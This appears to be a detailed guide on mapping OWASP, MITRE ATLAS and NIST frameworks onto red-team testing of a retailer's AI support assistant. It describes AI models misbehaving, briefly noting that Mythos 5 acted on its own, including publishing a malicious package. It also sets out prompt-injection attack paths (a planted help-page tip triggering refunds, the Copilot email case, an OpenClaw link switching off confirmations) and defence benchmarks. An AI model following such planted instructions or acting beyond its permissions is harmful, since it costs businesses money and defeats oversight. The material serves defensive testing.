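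ATLAS comes closest to describing a model acting on its own in Deploy AI Agent, a January 2026 technique in which an attacker launches an agent inside a victim's systems. MITRE notes that the agent's freedom to choose its own methods "also represents a loss of control for the adversary". But an attacker still starts the agent, and no attacker did so in Anthropic's 2026 incidents. A tester could use ATLAS to describe much of what Mythos 5 did, including publishing a malicious package, but would have to treat the model as the adversary.

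This is a reasonable limit for a catalogue of attacks, and MITRE doesn't apply it so strictly to its mitigations, some of which also reduce unsafe advice and false answers. When Larkfield's testers record an accident, they can use an ATLAS technique's name to describe the mechanism, as long as they add that it wasn't an attack. Without that note, a manager tallying ATLAS labels would count the agent's mistakes as break-in attempts.

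### Safety harms as the result of an attack

ATLAS includes harm to people at the end of an attack. The External Harms technique (AML.T0048), which has five sub-techniques, covers attackers who use their access to a system to harm an organisation, its users or the public. It is unusual because it names a result instead of a method.

| Sub-technique | What it covers | Maturity | Example at Larkfield |
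|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Harm | Money or property lost to theft, fraud or pressure | Realized | A thief obtains a refund for an undamaged kettle |
| Reputational Harm | Loss of public trust in an organisation | Demonstrated | A planted instruction makes the assistant insult customers |
| Societal Harm | Harm to the public or to vulnerable groups | Realized | An attacker makes the assistant show vulgar content to children |
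| User Harm | Harm to individual victims of the attack | Realized | A stranger's edit to a help page leads to a scalding |
| AI Intellectual Property Theft | Theft of models, training data or similar assets | Realized | Someone copies the supplier's model by sending it a huge number of questions |

The scalding fits User Harm less neatly than the table suggests, because MITRE's description of that category mentions financial and reputational damage but not physical injury. The description does refer to "a variety of harm types", so an injury probably belongs there. If an employee's typing error on the same help page caused the same burn, External Harms would not apply, because nobody would have abused the system.

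ATLAS does record some safety failures, including that of Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Tay produced abusive messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 24 hours. MITRE lists this as an incident, names 4chan users as the attackers and describes their messages to Tay as a coordinated attack. If Tay had produced the same kind of abuse after ordinary conversations, MITRE would have had no attack to describe.

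Putting the harm last lets an investigator start from a burned customer and work back through the steps that led there. It helps much less in judging severity. User Harm covers both a customer who loses £5 and one who goes to hospital, so Larkfield still needs the risk tolerances it wrote with NIST's framework to decide which finding is more urgent.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks as separate techniques

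OWASP's 2025 edition lists jailbreaks under LLM01 with all other prompt injections. ATLAS has had a separate entry for jailbreaks, AML.T0054, since October 2023.

The best argument for separate entries is that a jailbreak doesn't always involve a prompt. According to MITRE, someone with a copy of a model can also retrain it, edit its internal numbers or remove its safety mechanisms. These methods inject no text, so OWASP's grouping doesn't fit them well. This matters little to Larkfield, which rents its model and can't alter it, so its testers will attempt jailbreaks only through text or uploaded pictures.

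ATLAS partly supports OWASP's grouping. The first jailbreak strategy MITRE lists is overriding earlier instructions, which is also the usual description of prompt injection. MITRE's entry on direct injection includes getting a model to generate harmful content. Two careful testers could therefore label the same transcript differently.

Separate records are still more useful, because twelve LLM01 findings might mean that the assistant swore twelve times or that it paid twelve refunds it shouldn't have. The swearing is mostly a matter for the model's supplier, while Larkfield can fix the refunds in its own code. Testers can usually choose the label by asking whether the text got past the supplier's rules or Larkfield's. Some transcripts will need both labels, because MITRE also describes attackers who jailbreak an agent to use its tools.

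ATLAS further divides prompt injection into direct, indirect and triggered forms. MITRE added the triggered form in November 2025 for agents. In this form, the planted text has no effect until a particular event occurs, such as the arrival of an email. Testers who plant a harmless line and check only the agent's next reply could miss a triggered injection, so they also need to try the events that make the agent act.

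### From a planted tip to a refund

Suppose Larkfield lets customers post tips under its help pages, and the assistant's search covers those tips. A thief has bought a £45 kettle that works perfectly and wants a refund while keeping the kettle. Planting an instruction in a tip may be safer for the thief than typing it into the chat, because Larkfield may check chat messages more carefully than its own help pages. It also leaves the thief's conversation with the assistant looking innocent.

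| Step | What happens | Tactic | Technique | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The thief notices that the assistant's answers repeat customers' tips | Reconnaissance | Gather RAG-Indexed Targets (AML.T0064) | Demonstrated |
| 2 | The thief learns that the assistant has a refund tool | Discovery | Discover AI Agent Configuration: Tool Definitions (AML.T0084.001) | Demonstrated |
| 3 | The thief writes an instruction meant to trigger a refund | Resource Development | LLM Prompt Crafting (AML.T0065) | Realized |
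| 4 | The thief posts it as a tip | Initial Access | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093) | Demonstrated |
| 5 | The thief asks an ordinary question about kettles, and the model reads the tip and follows it | Execution | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) | Demonstrated |
| **Control** | **An employee must approve the refund before the tool runs** | | | |
| 6 | Larkfield's code runs the refund tool at the model's request | Privilege Escalation | AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) | Demonstrated |
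| 7 | Larkfield loses £45 | Impact | External Harms: Financial Harm (AML.T0048.000) | Realized |

A technique can serve more than one tactic, so the table gives the one that suits each step. Step 5 fits Execution only loosely, because ATLAS describes that tactic as running malicious code and the thief's tip is ordinary prose. Privilege Escalation suits step 6 better, because the thief uses the assistant's power to issue refunds, which a customer doesn't have.

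The choice of technique can also change the maturity label. The thief's tip in step 4 could count as RAG Poisoning, which is labeled "demonstrated". If the assistant reaches the help pages through a tool, the tip could also count as AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning, which is only "feasible". MITRE says this last technique can overlap with the one in the table. Larkfield's testers should choose the closest technique and mention the others, so that nobody assumes the risk is different because the attack was classified differently.

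Every step has at least been demonstrated, but that doesn't show that anyone has carried out the whole sequence. The nearest case study is an August 2024 exercise in which researchers at Zenity attacked Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Copilot added incoming emails to the material it searched. The researchers sent an email containing false bank details and an injection, so that an employee who asked Copilot for a supplier's details would receive the attackers' account number. The injection also manipulated the source reference in Copilot's answer to make the details look trustworthy. An employee still had to make the transfer and might have noticed something odd. At Larkfield the software makes the payment itself, so nobody has a chance to notice first unless the company adds an approval step.

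An employee has to give the approval. MITRE suggests that agents that have read untrusted text ask the user to confirm an action, which works well when the user is the victim, but here the user is the thief and would confirm it. The check also has to apply to every refund, because an attacker can use a technique listed in ATLAS to delay an injected instruction until a later message, when a check tied to the untrusted text may no longer apply.

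Larkfield could break the chain earlier by keeping customers' tips out of the search. That would stop this thief, but another could hide an instruction in a photograph of a broken kettle. The £50 limit in the payment code doesn't break the chain, because the kettle cost £45, but it caps the loss. An employee's approval could also catch some of the forty refunds that nobody requested, although ATLAS describes no attack path that leads to them.

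### Chokepoints and the OpenClaw investigation

The refund tool is a chokepoint, a step that many attacks share. A planted tip, an altered photograph and a hostile chat message all have to reach it before any money moves. Testers who draw several attack paths side by side can see which steps recur, and a control at one of those steps is likely to stop more attacks than a control at a step that only one path uses.

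MITRE used this method on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can make decisions and complete tasks without continuous human supervision. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how a team mapped the behaviour in OpenClaw incidents to ATLAS and diagrammed the flow of the attacks. The team used these diagrams to identify the chokepoint techniques that attackers rely on.

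Sundar's announcement doesn't name the chokepoints, but the July data file suggests some likely ones. Six of its entries date from 30 January 2026, ten days before the announcement, and suit attacks on an agent like OpenClaw. They cover poisoned tools, malicious links, escapes from an isolated environment, software exploits that steal passwords, software exploits that get past defences, and the use of a victim's agent to carry out an attacker's commands.

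The entry on using a victim's agent describes an attacker who takes control through prompt injection, acts through the agent's tools and may keep control by changing its configuration. The entry on escaping isolation also includes an example of a configuration change, which turns off safety features or requests for confirmation. Injection, tool use and configuration changes are therefore good candidates for chokepoints, though this is an inference from MITRE's wording.

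Larkfield's attack path already includes the tool, but not the configuration. An attacker who could edit the assistant's system prompt or tool settings would affect every chat at once, without planting a tip or waiting for the search to find it. The testers should check who can make those edits and whether anyone would notice one.

### Growth since late 2025

ATLAS grew from 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in September 2025 to 101 and 77 in July 2026, a 59% increase in the combined total. Much of the growth concerns agents. In the July file, 27 entries apply only to agentic AI, and 26 of those date from 30 September 2025 or later. The exception is AI Agent Tool Invocation, the technique in step 6 of the refund path, which dates from 2023.

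*MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide from the security company Vectra AI, attributes 14 agent-focused techniques to an October 2025 update made with Zenity. Fourteen entries in MITRE's file are dated 30 September, so these are probably the same batch. They cover altering an agent's memory, discovering its tools and using those tools to send out stolen data.

The newest entries go into more detail. In July 2026, MITRE divided the poisoning of agent tools into three sub-techniques, according to which part of the tool the attacker has altered:

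- **The description that the model reads (demonstrated).** An attacker can hide instructions in it. If Larkfield connected a parcel-tracking tool with a poisoned description, the text could change how the assistant uses its refund tool, even if nobody ever tracked a parcel.
- **The tool's code (realized).** An email tool might send each message correctly while secretly copying it to a stranger. The model doesn't have to follow any malicious instruction, so training it to resist injections wouldn't help.
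- **The results that the tool returns (feasible).** A tracking tool might add an instruction to a genuine delivery date.

The catalogue can grow without agents becoming more dangerous, because some new entries only divide older ones more finely. For example, Cost Harvesting, which means running up a victim's bill, has been in ATLAS since 2021 and gained three sub-techniques in March 2026. MITRE labels eight of the 27 agent-only entries (30%) as realized, compared with 38% of the whole catalogue. The gap is small and many of the agent-only entries are new, so the gap may close as MITRE investigates more incidents.

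*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates ATLAS more often, with monthly releases. It also reports that a project with 16 outside organisations, including Microsoft, JPMorganChase and CrowdStrike, helped develop, update or expand more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. The project also added a maturity filter to the website and set up a faster way to investigate major incidents.

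Monthly releases give testers newer attacks to try, but they also make test plans go out of date sooner. Technique numbers can also disappear. In the July file they run from 0000 to 0115, but 15 of those 116 numbers are missing. Larkfield should record the release beside each number, as in "AML.T0053, release 2026.07", and check for new agent entries before each round of tests.

Old descriptions of ATLAS also cause mistakes. Some commentary from 2026 says the catalogue lacks lateral movement (spreading from one system to another) and command and control (sending orders to systems an attacker has taken over). The July 2026 file lists both as tactics. Command and Control dates from April 2024, and Lateral Movement from October 2025. A Larkfield tester who trusted the commentary might not check whether someone who stole a support employee's login could move on to the dashboard where staff edit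 the assistant's instructions.

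## Controls on which the three documents agree

Requiring an employee's approval, which would have stopped the kettle thief, is one of the few controls that OWASP, MITRE and NIST all recommend. OWASP and MITRE agree on several more. The table compares nine practices, using identifiers from OWASP's 2025 edition, the July 2026 release of ATLAS (without the "AML." prefix) and the outcomes in NIST's AI RMF 1.0.

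| Practice | OWASP | ATLAS | NIST | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege for tools | LLM06: fewer tools, functions and permissions | M0026 to M0028: permissions for agents and tools | No specific outcome | OWASP and ATLAS |
| Treating model output as untrusted | LLM05: check output before other software uses it | M0033: validate what enters and leaves each tool | No specific outcome | OWASP and ATLAS |
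| Separating and labelling outside content | LLM01: separate and mark untrusted text | M0021: tell the model to treat it as data; M0030: restrict tools once it arrives | No specific outcome | OWASP and ATLAS |
| Keeping secrets out of the system prompt | LLM07: store them elsewhere | M0020 covers only detecting and blocking them | No specific outcome | OWASP |
| Human approval for consequential actions | LLM01 and LLM06 | M0029 | Map 3.5: define human oversight | All three |
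| Checking the origin of models and data | LLM03: check suppliers and verify models | M0013, M0014, M0023, M0025 | Map 4.1 and Manage 3.1: risks from other companies' components | All three |
| Limits on use and cost | LLM10 | M0004, M0036 | No specific outcome | OWASP and ATLAS |
| Logging and monitoring | LLM06: log what tools do | M0024 | Measure 2.4: monitor the system in use | All three |
| Incident response | LLM06 mentions it briefly | No dedicated entry | Manage 4.3: track, respond to and recover from incidents | Mainly NIST |

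All three documents support only three of the nine controls, though red teaming could be counted as a fourth. NIST's framework describes what an organisation should achieve but rarely how, so it has little about tools or prompts. SP 800-53, NIST's general security catalogue, includes least privilege, and a company that already follows the catalogue could extend the same rules to its assistant.

The three documents' agreement on a control is weaker evidence for it than three independent opinions would be. MITRE's entry on guardrails cites the OWASP list, and its entry on red-teaming cites both OWASP and NIST. MITRE added its entries on agents' permissions and human approval in October 2025, almost a year after OWASP published similar advice. How well a control works in a particular application is a better reason to adopt it than the documents' agreement.

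### Least privilege and limits in code

OWASP applies least privilege in stages. Developers first remove the tools an agent doesn't need, then remove unnecessary functions from the remaining tools, and then restrict the account that each tool uses. In one of OWASP's examples, a shopping assistant can read a table of products but can't open other tables or change any records. The database enforces these limits regardless of the model's output.

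MITRE adds the rule that an agent acting on behalf of one person should have no permission that the person lacks. Larkfield's lookup tool can follow this rule by using the customer's account. The refund tool can't, because customers aren't allowed to pay themselves refunds, so Larkfield has to limit that tool in the payment code.

Before issuing a refund, the code can check that the order belongs to the signed-in customer, that nobody has already refunded it, and that the amount exceeds neither £50 nor the price paid. It can also restrict refunds to the original card. OWASP uses the term "complete mediation" for checking every request against such rules.

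Someone has to write and maintain these rules, and an honest customer with a broken £80 mixer has to wait for an employee. The code also has to enforce Larkfield's limits on sudden losses and on how much one customer can collect, although a thief could get around the customer limit by opening several accounts.

Larkfield could also add a "request refund" button outside the chat and have the code reject any refund without a recorded click. That would have stopped all forty unrequested refunds, whatever caused them, but it wouldn't stop the kettle thief, who would press the button.

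### Model output, outside text and secrets

MITRE advises checking the model's output outside the agent. Larkfield's code might accept a refund request only if it contains a real order number, an amount and a reason from a fixed list. The chat window might load pictures only from Larkfield's own website, which would stop attackers from using the image link to steal conversations. These checks take little effort and reliably catch malformed requests, but they would still accept a £45 refund request on a genuine order when the kettle works perfectly.

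Putting markers around each help-page passage takes even less work, but the model can still follow an instruction inside a marked passage. MITRE's stricter option is to restrict an agent's tools once untrusted text has entered its context (all the text the model is working from).

The stricter option suits an agent that mostly reads trusted material. Larkfield's assistant reads untrusted text in every chat, starting with the customer's first message, so applying the rule literally would disable the refund tool. Larkfield could instead block refunds only in chats where the assistant has retrieved a customer's tip.

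Secrets are simpler to handle because the model rarely needs them. The code that runs the lookup can hold the password for the order database and pass only the result to the model. A filter that checks replies for passwords is a useful backup, but it has to recognise the password in whatever form the model writes it.

Moving a secret out of the prompt isn't enough if the model's output can still reach it. MITRE describes a 2023 exercise against MathGPT, an application that answered maths questions by running code that GPT-3 wrote. A tester got it to run code that revealed its GPT-3 access key, which was in the server's settings. Larkfield's assistant can't run code, and the exercise is a good reason to keep it that way.

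### When staff stop reading approval requests

Larkfield pays about 20,000 refunds a year. If an employee spends two minutes checking each one, the work takes about 670 hours a year and costs roughly £10,000 at £15 an hour. That is twice the £5,000 a year Larkfield decided it could afford to lose through mistakes.

Keeping the employee attentive may be harder than paying for their time. If five refunds in every thousand are wrong, the employee will see a wrong one about every four days. After a few weeks of mostly good requests, many people would start approving requests without reading them. NIST lists automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, among the risks of generative AI.

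MITRE acknowledges that approvals take time and suggests matching them to the consequences of the action. Minor, repetitive tasks may need very little oversight, while a serious action may need approval from several people. Larkfield's written tolerances already do this by letting a customer collect up to £50 a month in refunds without approval. If one refund in twenty exceeds that limit, staff will see about three requests a day and have time to examine each one. The kettle thief would still get away with £45 once, but staff could stay alert for larger losses.

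The employee also needs to see more than the assistant's summary before deciding, because a planted instruction can change the summary as easily as the refund request. Anthropic's monitor had a similar weakness when it relied on Mythos 5's written reasoning. Larkfield should show staff the customer's own words, the photograph and the order history.

An approval step is useless if an attacker can switch it off. In a February 2026 exercise recorded in ATLAS, researchers at DepthFirst showed that a malicious link could change the settings of the open-source agent OpenClaw so that it stopped asking for confirmation. Larkfield should put the approval step in its payment system, where changes to the assistant's settings won't affect it.

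### Checking where models and data come from

MITRE recommends checksums and digital signatures for models and software, a list of every component, and a history of each dataset. A developer who checks a downloaded model against the publisher's checksum has to get that checksum from somewhere an attacker can't alter. Otherwise, an attacker could replace both the model and the checksum, and the two would still match.

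A matching checksum doesn't show that the publisher is honest. In a 2025 incident recorded in ATLAS, somebody impersonated the email service Postmark and published a tool that let AI agents send messages through it. The first versions worked properly. Once the tool passed 1,000 downloads a week, the impostor released a version that secretly copied every email to an outside address. A checksum would have matched, because the file was the one its publisher meant to release. Reviewing each update before installing it gives better protection, but it takes time and can delay urgent security fixes.

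These checks can't verify a rented model, because Larkfield never receives the file. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies of language models supplied as online services and found that all the cryptographic and hardware protections against a dishonest supplier require the supplier's cooperation. Larkfield can use its contract to ask for advance notice of model changes, and it can send the model the same questions every week. A sudden change in the answers would suggest that the supplier has altered something, though it wouldn't show what.

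Larkfield has much more control over its help pages. Keeping each page's earlier versions and a record of who changed it lets staff quickly find and reverse a dangerous edit, whether it came from a stranger or an employee's typing error.

### Use limits, logs and incident response

Because one message can start many model calls, MITRE advises setting limits across the whole task, including on tool calls, repeated attempts and money spent. If Larkfield ends any task after twenty tool calls, the limit will stop both an assistant stuck in a loop and an attacker trying to run up the bill. It will also cut off a few honest customers with complicated problems. Limits do little against an attack that needs only one message, and attackers can spread their requests over many accounts.

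Researchers have given this subject less attention than prompt injection. Of the studies Zhou and colleagues selected, 44.2% concerned whether a model behaves as it should, while only 13.3% concerned availability and cost, accountability, or whether customers receive the model they pay for. Larkfield will probably have to set its limits by watching its own traffic.

OWASP says that logging and rate limits won't prevent excessive agency but can reduce the damage. MITRE recommends recording an agent's intermediate steps and its final answers. From this log, Larkfield could see what the assistant had read before each of the forty refunds and whether the same passage appeared every time. The log is little help if nobody reads it, so the payment code should raise an alarm when refund requests arrive without a customer's click.

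NIST's framework gives incident response the most attention of the three documents, but it leaves the details to each organisation. For the planted tip, Larkfield's plan might be to switch off refunds, save the logs, remove the tip and search for other chats that retrieved it. Staff should then contact any customers whose data or money was involved. The same plan would work for refunds the assistant made by mistake, except that staff would look for a fault instead of a planted instruction.

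### Assuming that someone will fool the model

Most of these controls follow OWASP's advice to plan for someone fooling the model. Invicti quotes the 2026 edition's version of this advice: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." Filters and model training are meant instead to make successful attacks rarer.

A filter blocks text that looks malicious, before the model reads it or after the model produces it. Filters and training are both worth having because fewer successful attacks mean fewer losses and approval requests. But neither gives a model the firm boundary that parameterised queries give a database. MITRE also warns that fine-tuning, or further training for a particular job, can remove safe behaviour the model learned earlier.

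Simon Willison, a software developer, considers a design dangerous if it combines private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and concluded that an application with this combination needs better controls before it needs insurance. Larkfield's assistant has all three if its chat window loads outside pictures, and blocking those pictures removes one of them. The test doesn't cover the refund thief, though, because stealing a refund requires no private data.

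Beurer-Kellner and colleagues described several design patterns in 2025 that limit what an agent can do after reading untrusted text. In one, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never reads their results. Larkfield could use it for a simple menu of order tracking, returns and complaints. In another, the model commits to a plan before it reads any outside material, so a tip planted in that material can't add a refund to a plan for answering a question about kettles. The drawback is that the agent can't change its plan when it finds something unexpected but genuine.

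CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses two models. One writes a short program from the user's request alone. The other, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and extracts facts such as an order number. Ordinary code then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks any action that would break a rule about how that data may be used. Untrusted material could still give the second model a false fact, but it couldn't cause the system to send a customer's address to a stranger unless the rules allowed it.

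### What prompt-injection defences stop and what they cost

Researchers often test these defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents. According to *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026), AgentDojo has 97 tasks and 629 security tests covering email, banking and travel. In a typical test, the agent is given an ordinary task, and an instruction is planted in something it reads. The attack succeeds if the agent follows that instruction. Researchers also measure usefulness, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when there is no attack.

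*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models. The table shows AgentDojo results for six of the defences. The success rates are for a fixed attack included in the benchmark, run against GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. With no defence, the attack succeeded in 43% to 88% of cases, depending on the type of task.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success | Lost usefulness |
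|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters out text that looks like an injection | 0% | A quarter to a half |
| ProtectAI | Filters out text that looks like an injection | 7.2% | A quarter to a half |
| DRIFT | Limits tools to a plan based on the user's request, and uses a model to spot conflicting instructions | 2.6% | 18 percentage points |
| Progent | Limits tools with a policy based on the user's request | At most 11% for any type of task | Up to 7 points |
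| ROPE | Checks where the data for sensitive actions came from | At most 11% for any type of task | Up to 7 points |
| CaMeL | Separates planning from reading and tracks data | Under 10% | The largest loss on four of the five models |

PIGuard removed so much harmless text that agents failed many of their ordinary tasks, although its attack results alone look perfect. Ma and colleagues judged CaMeL the most effective defence overall, but it usually reduced usefulness the most. On these figures, Progent and ROPE seem to balance protection and usefulness better. Spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart, was among the less effective defences.

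Testing with a fixed attack also makes some defences look stronger than they are. When Ma and colleagues used attacks that adapted to the defence, most of the filters that had looked strong, including PIGuard, did considerably worse. CaMeL and ROPE held up much better because rewording an instruction doesn't change where it came from, but their protection still depends on someone writing the right rules.

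Model training can matter more than an added defence. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, followed the fixed attack in 0.3% of cases with no defence. Adding DRIFT left that rate at 0.3% but reduced the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 70.2% to 45.6%. A company should therefore test a defence on its own model before adopting it. Even 0.3% may be too high when an attacker can keep trying, since 1,000 independent attempts at that rate would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

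Agents were most vulnerable when the user left the choice of action to outside material, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. On GPT-4o-mini with no defence, the fixed attack succeeded in 87.5% of these cases, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more precise types of request. Larkfield could reduce this risk by asking customers to select an order and a remedy, instead of letting the assistant work out what "sort out my order" means.

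These results apply only partly to Larkfield, because Ma and colleagues assumed an honest user and an attack from outside material. A defence that permits whatever the user asks for can protect an honest customer from a planted tip, but it won't protect Larkfield from a customer who lies about a cracked kettle. Larkfield therefore still needs the limits in the payment code.

The tests also used simulated services and mostly small or older models, so the success rates are weak evidence of how the leading models of December 2026 would perform. Zhou and colleagues found that researchers had tested defences on live commercial services less than half as often as attacks. The comparison between types of defence is probably more reliable than any single percentage.

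### Where safety and security controls help or hinder each other

Least privilege, human approval and monitoring serve both safety and security because they limit the effects of a failure, whatever its cause. OWASP's AI Exchange, a guide to AI security that is separate from the Top 10, groups oversight and least privilege as protection against a model that misbehaves "by mistake or by manipulation". Spending limits and incident response also serve both purposes. Labelling outside text, protecting secrets and verifying signatures mainly serve security, although a record of where data came from can also help to trace an accidental error.

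None of the nine practices does much to prevent the pressure cooker advice. The assistant uses no tool when it tells a customer to open a hot lid, and an employee can't approve every sentence it writes. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP's 2026 edition recommends basing answers on authoritative, current sources, and MITRE suggests checking replies against trusted material. These checks mainly serve safety, but they also depend on security, because a false answer will pass if a stranger has edited the page used to check it.

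For its most dangerous products, Larkfield could apply the principle behind the refund cap to safety instructions. When a customer asks about opening a pressure cooker, ordinary code could display the manufacturer's instructions verbatim, and the model would only have to identify the subject. The customer would get a stiffer, less personal answer, but the model couldn't change the warning. The method fails if the model fails to identify the subject, so Larkfield might show the warning in every chat that mentions the product.

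Some security controls can make an application less safe. A filter that removes text resembling an instruction could also remove "do not open the lid until the pressure has dropped", because a safety warning is an instruction. Larkfield should check that the filter doesn't remove its warnings. A usage limit could cut off a customer in the middle of an urgent question. Shutting down the whole assistant during an attack would remove good safety advice, including the manufacturer's warnings, so it would be better to disable only the refund tool.

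Logging can conflict with privacy. Full transcripts help staff investigate both injuries and attacks, but they also contain addresses and complaints that a thief might want. OWASP's AI Exchange recommends limiting how much data an organisation keeps and for how long. Larkfield might delete full chats after 30 days and keep only a record of tool calls, unless an investigation is open. It would then lose some evidence about problems that take longer to emerge.

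How much to disclose is harder to settle, because the same facts can help users and attackers. MITRE ATLAS advises organisations to limit what they publish about the AI in their products, while the NIST framework lists transparency among the characteristics of a trustworthy system. If Larkfield explains that its assistant can refund up to £50 without a human, customers will know what to expect, but a thief could keep claims within that limit. Publishing the limit is still reasonable, because a thief could discover it with a few claims and the payment code enforces it either way. There is less reason to publish the exact conditions that trigger a fraud check, since customers gain little from knowing them and a thief could use them to avoid the check.

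## Running and scoring tests for both kinds of failure

Larkfield has capped refunds in its payment code, limited the lookup tool to the signed-in customer's orders and arranged for staff to approve larger payments. Its testers must now check whether these controls work and how the assistant treats customers who aren't trying to attack it. In both cases they send the assistant text and see what happens, but the messages and the rules for what counts as a failure differ.

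### The four phases in OWASP's guide

OWASP's GenAI Red Teaming Guide of January 2025 divides testing into four phases, starting with the model and ending with the people who rely on it. The last two columns apply the phases to Larkfield.

| Phase | What testers examine | A safety test | A security test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The model alone: bias, toxic output, resistance to jailbreaks | Ask the bare model when a pressure cooker is safe to open | Try known jailbreaks on the bare model |
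| Implementation | The system prompt, filters and retrieved documents | See whether a filter strips warnings from help pages | Plant an instruction in a help page |
| System | Tools, accounts, suppliers and ordinary software | Ask for a refund when the customer has two similar orders | Request another customer's order from the lookup tool |
| Runtime | Staff, customers and business processes | See whether staff notice a wrong refund among many good ones | Use urgent wording to rush an employee into approving a refund |

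Separate phases help testers locate a fault. OWASP gives the example of the image link that can leak a conversation. Testers may find that the model will write such a link in the model phase, but that the chat window refuses to load it in the system phase, so the attack fails even though the model's weakness remains. OWASP doesn't expect a team to run the phases all at once or in strict order. Larkfield could start with the system phase, because its own code is the part it can fix.

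Some of the most useful tests don't involve the model. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* recommends sending made-up tool requests straight to the code that checks them. Larkfield's testers can ask the payment code for a £51 refund, a second refund on the same order and a refund on a stranger's order. Ordinary code should refuse all three every time, so a single acceptance reveals a bug without any need for statistics.

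The guide bases its scope on NIST's work. It places red teaming under Map 5.1, which covers the likelihood and size of impacts, and divides risks by source and lifecycle stage, as the Generative AI Profile does. It recommends starting threat modelling from the profile, ATLAS and STRIDE, an older method for listing threats to software. OWASP warns that STRIDE misses many social harms, such as bias. ATLAS has no entries for accidents, so a team that took all its ideas from ATLAS would write only tests that simulate attacks.

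The guide doesn't explain how to turn an ATLAS technique into a test, but Larkfield can use the attack path it drew for the kettle thief. The testers post a tip containing an instruction, then check whether the search returns the tip, whether the model follows the instruction, and whether the payment code pays the refund. The OWASP AI Exchange advises inserting the text through the same route as real documents and confirming that the search finds it before judging the model. Otherwise, a tester who saw no refunds in 200 attempts might conclude that the model had resisted the instruction when it had never read the tip.

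### Attackers and ordinary users in Microsoft's tests

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's AI red team, which had completed more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. The team breaks each failure into five parts: the system, the actor, the methods, the weakness and the impact. Suppose a scammer sends an email with a hidden instruction to someone whose AI assistant summarises their mail, and the summary includes a malicious link. The assistant is the system, the scammer is the actor and the hidden instruction is the method. The weakness is that the model can't reliably tell instructions from data, and the impact could be stolen data or malicious software on the victim's computer.

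When planning a test, the team first asks what harm the product could do in its setting, then looks for ways to cause it. Larkfield's testers might begin with a scald, an emptied refund budget and a stranger at a customer's door. This should produce more relevant tests than starting from a list of well-known jailbreaks.

Microsoft's testers play attackers, but they also play ordinary users who run into a failure by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful response is probably worse when an innocent user receives it than when a jailbreaker receives the same text, yet they find that most safety research assumes a hostile user. At Larkfield, a tester could play a cook with a hot pan and hungry children who asks if there is a faster way to get the lid off. That message contains no attack, so a security tester might never think to send it.

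In one of Microsoft's safety cases, testers held long conversations with a chatbot while playing people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who talked about self-harm. The chatbot's replies could harm a user's mental health. Deciding which replies were risky took more than technical skill, and the team has been writing guidelines with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine.

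In one security case, an application that used AI to process video relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program. By uploading a specially made file, the testers could make the server send requests to internal systems that an outsider couldn't reach, a flaw called server-side request forgery. Microsoft updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network. A team that tested only prompts would have missed the flaw because it was in ordinary software.

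Microsoft labels its findings with ATLAS techniques where it can, but ATLAS suits neither case. The team described the video flaw with techniques from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue. It filed the distressed user's conversations partly under "Defense Evasion", although a grieving person isn't trying to evade anything. Larkfield could keep Microsoft's five parts and leave the ATLAS field blank when the actor is an honest customer.

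According to the team, traditional security flaws are usually reproducible, explainable and fairly easy to rate for severity. With harmful content, a tester who has found one bad reply may not know how often it will recur, why it happened or whether everyone would call it harmful. Standard sets of safety questions help testers compare models, but they measure harms that somebody has already defined. For security, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple methods often worked as well as mathematically sophisticated ones. In one test, a model that usually refused a typed request for illegal content often complied when the testers put the same request in a picture. Larkfield could easily copy this test because it accepts photographs of broken goods.

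### Who does the testing

Microsoft's red team finds problems and leaves the repairs to product teams. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. In some organisations, unlike at Microsoft, the people who attacked the system also proposed the fixes. Interviewees at outside firms described the job as imitating hackers to find technical flaws, while those employed by technology companies talked more about judging how systems and users responded.

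A company that hires an outside firm may therefore get only a security test when it thought it had bought a test of both safety and security. Larkfield's contract should include the pressure cooker questions and name someone qualified to judge the answers.

The interviews also suggest that late timing, management interference, uneven staffing and crude methods can weaken a test. Eleven participants described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release, when serious problems are expensive to fix. One participant's team managed to pause the sensors feeding a weather prediction system, and managers ordered the team to stop because the managers wanted the defenders to win. On a government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. Other testers worked from lists of banned words, one with four to five thousand entries.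 Such lists can catch insults but miss dangerous advice in polite language, such as telling someone to open a hot pressure cooker.

Seventeen interviews in one country can't show how common these problems are, and more than half of the participants had under a year's experience. But the incentive they describe doesn't depend on the country, because any manager who has announced a launch date has a reason to want a clean result. This supports NIST's advice to involve assessors who didn't build the system. Larkfield's testers could report to the director who approved the risk tolerances instead of to the manager launching the assistant.

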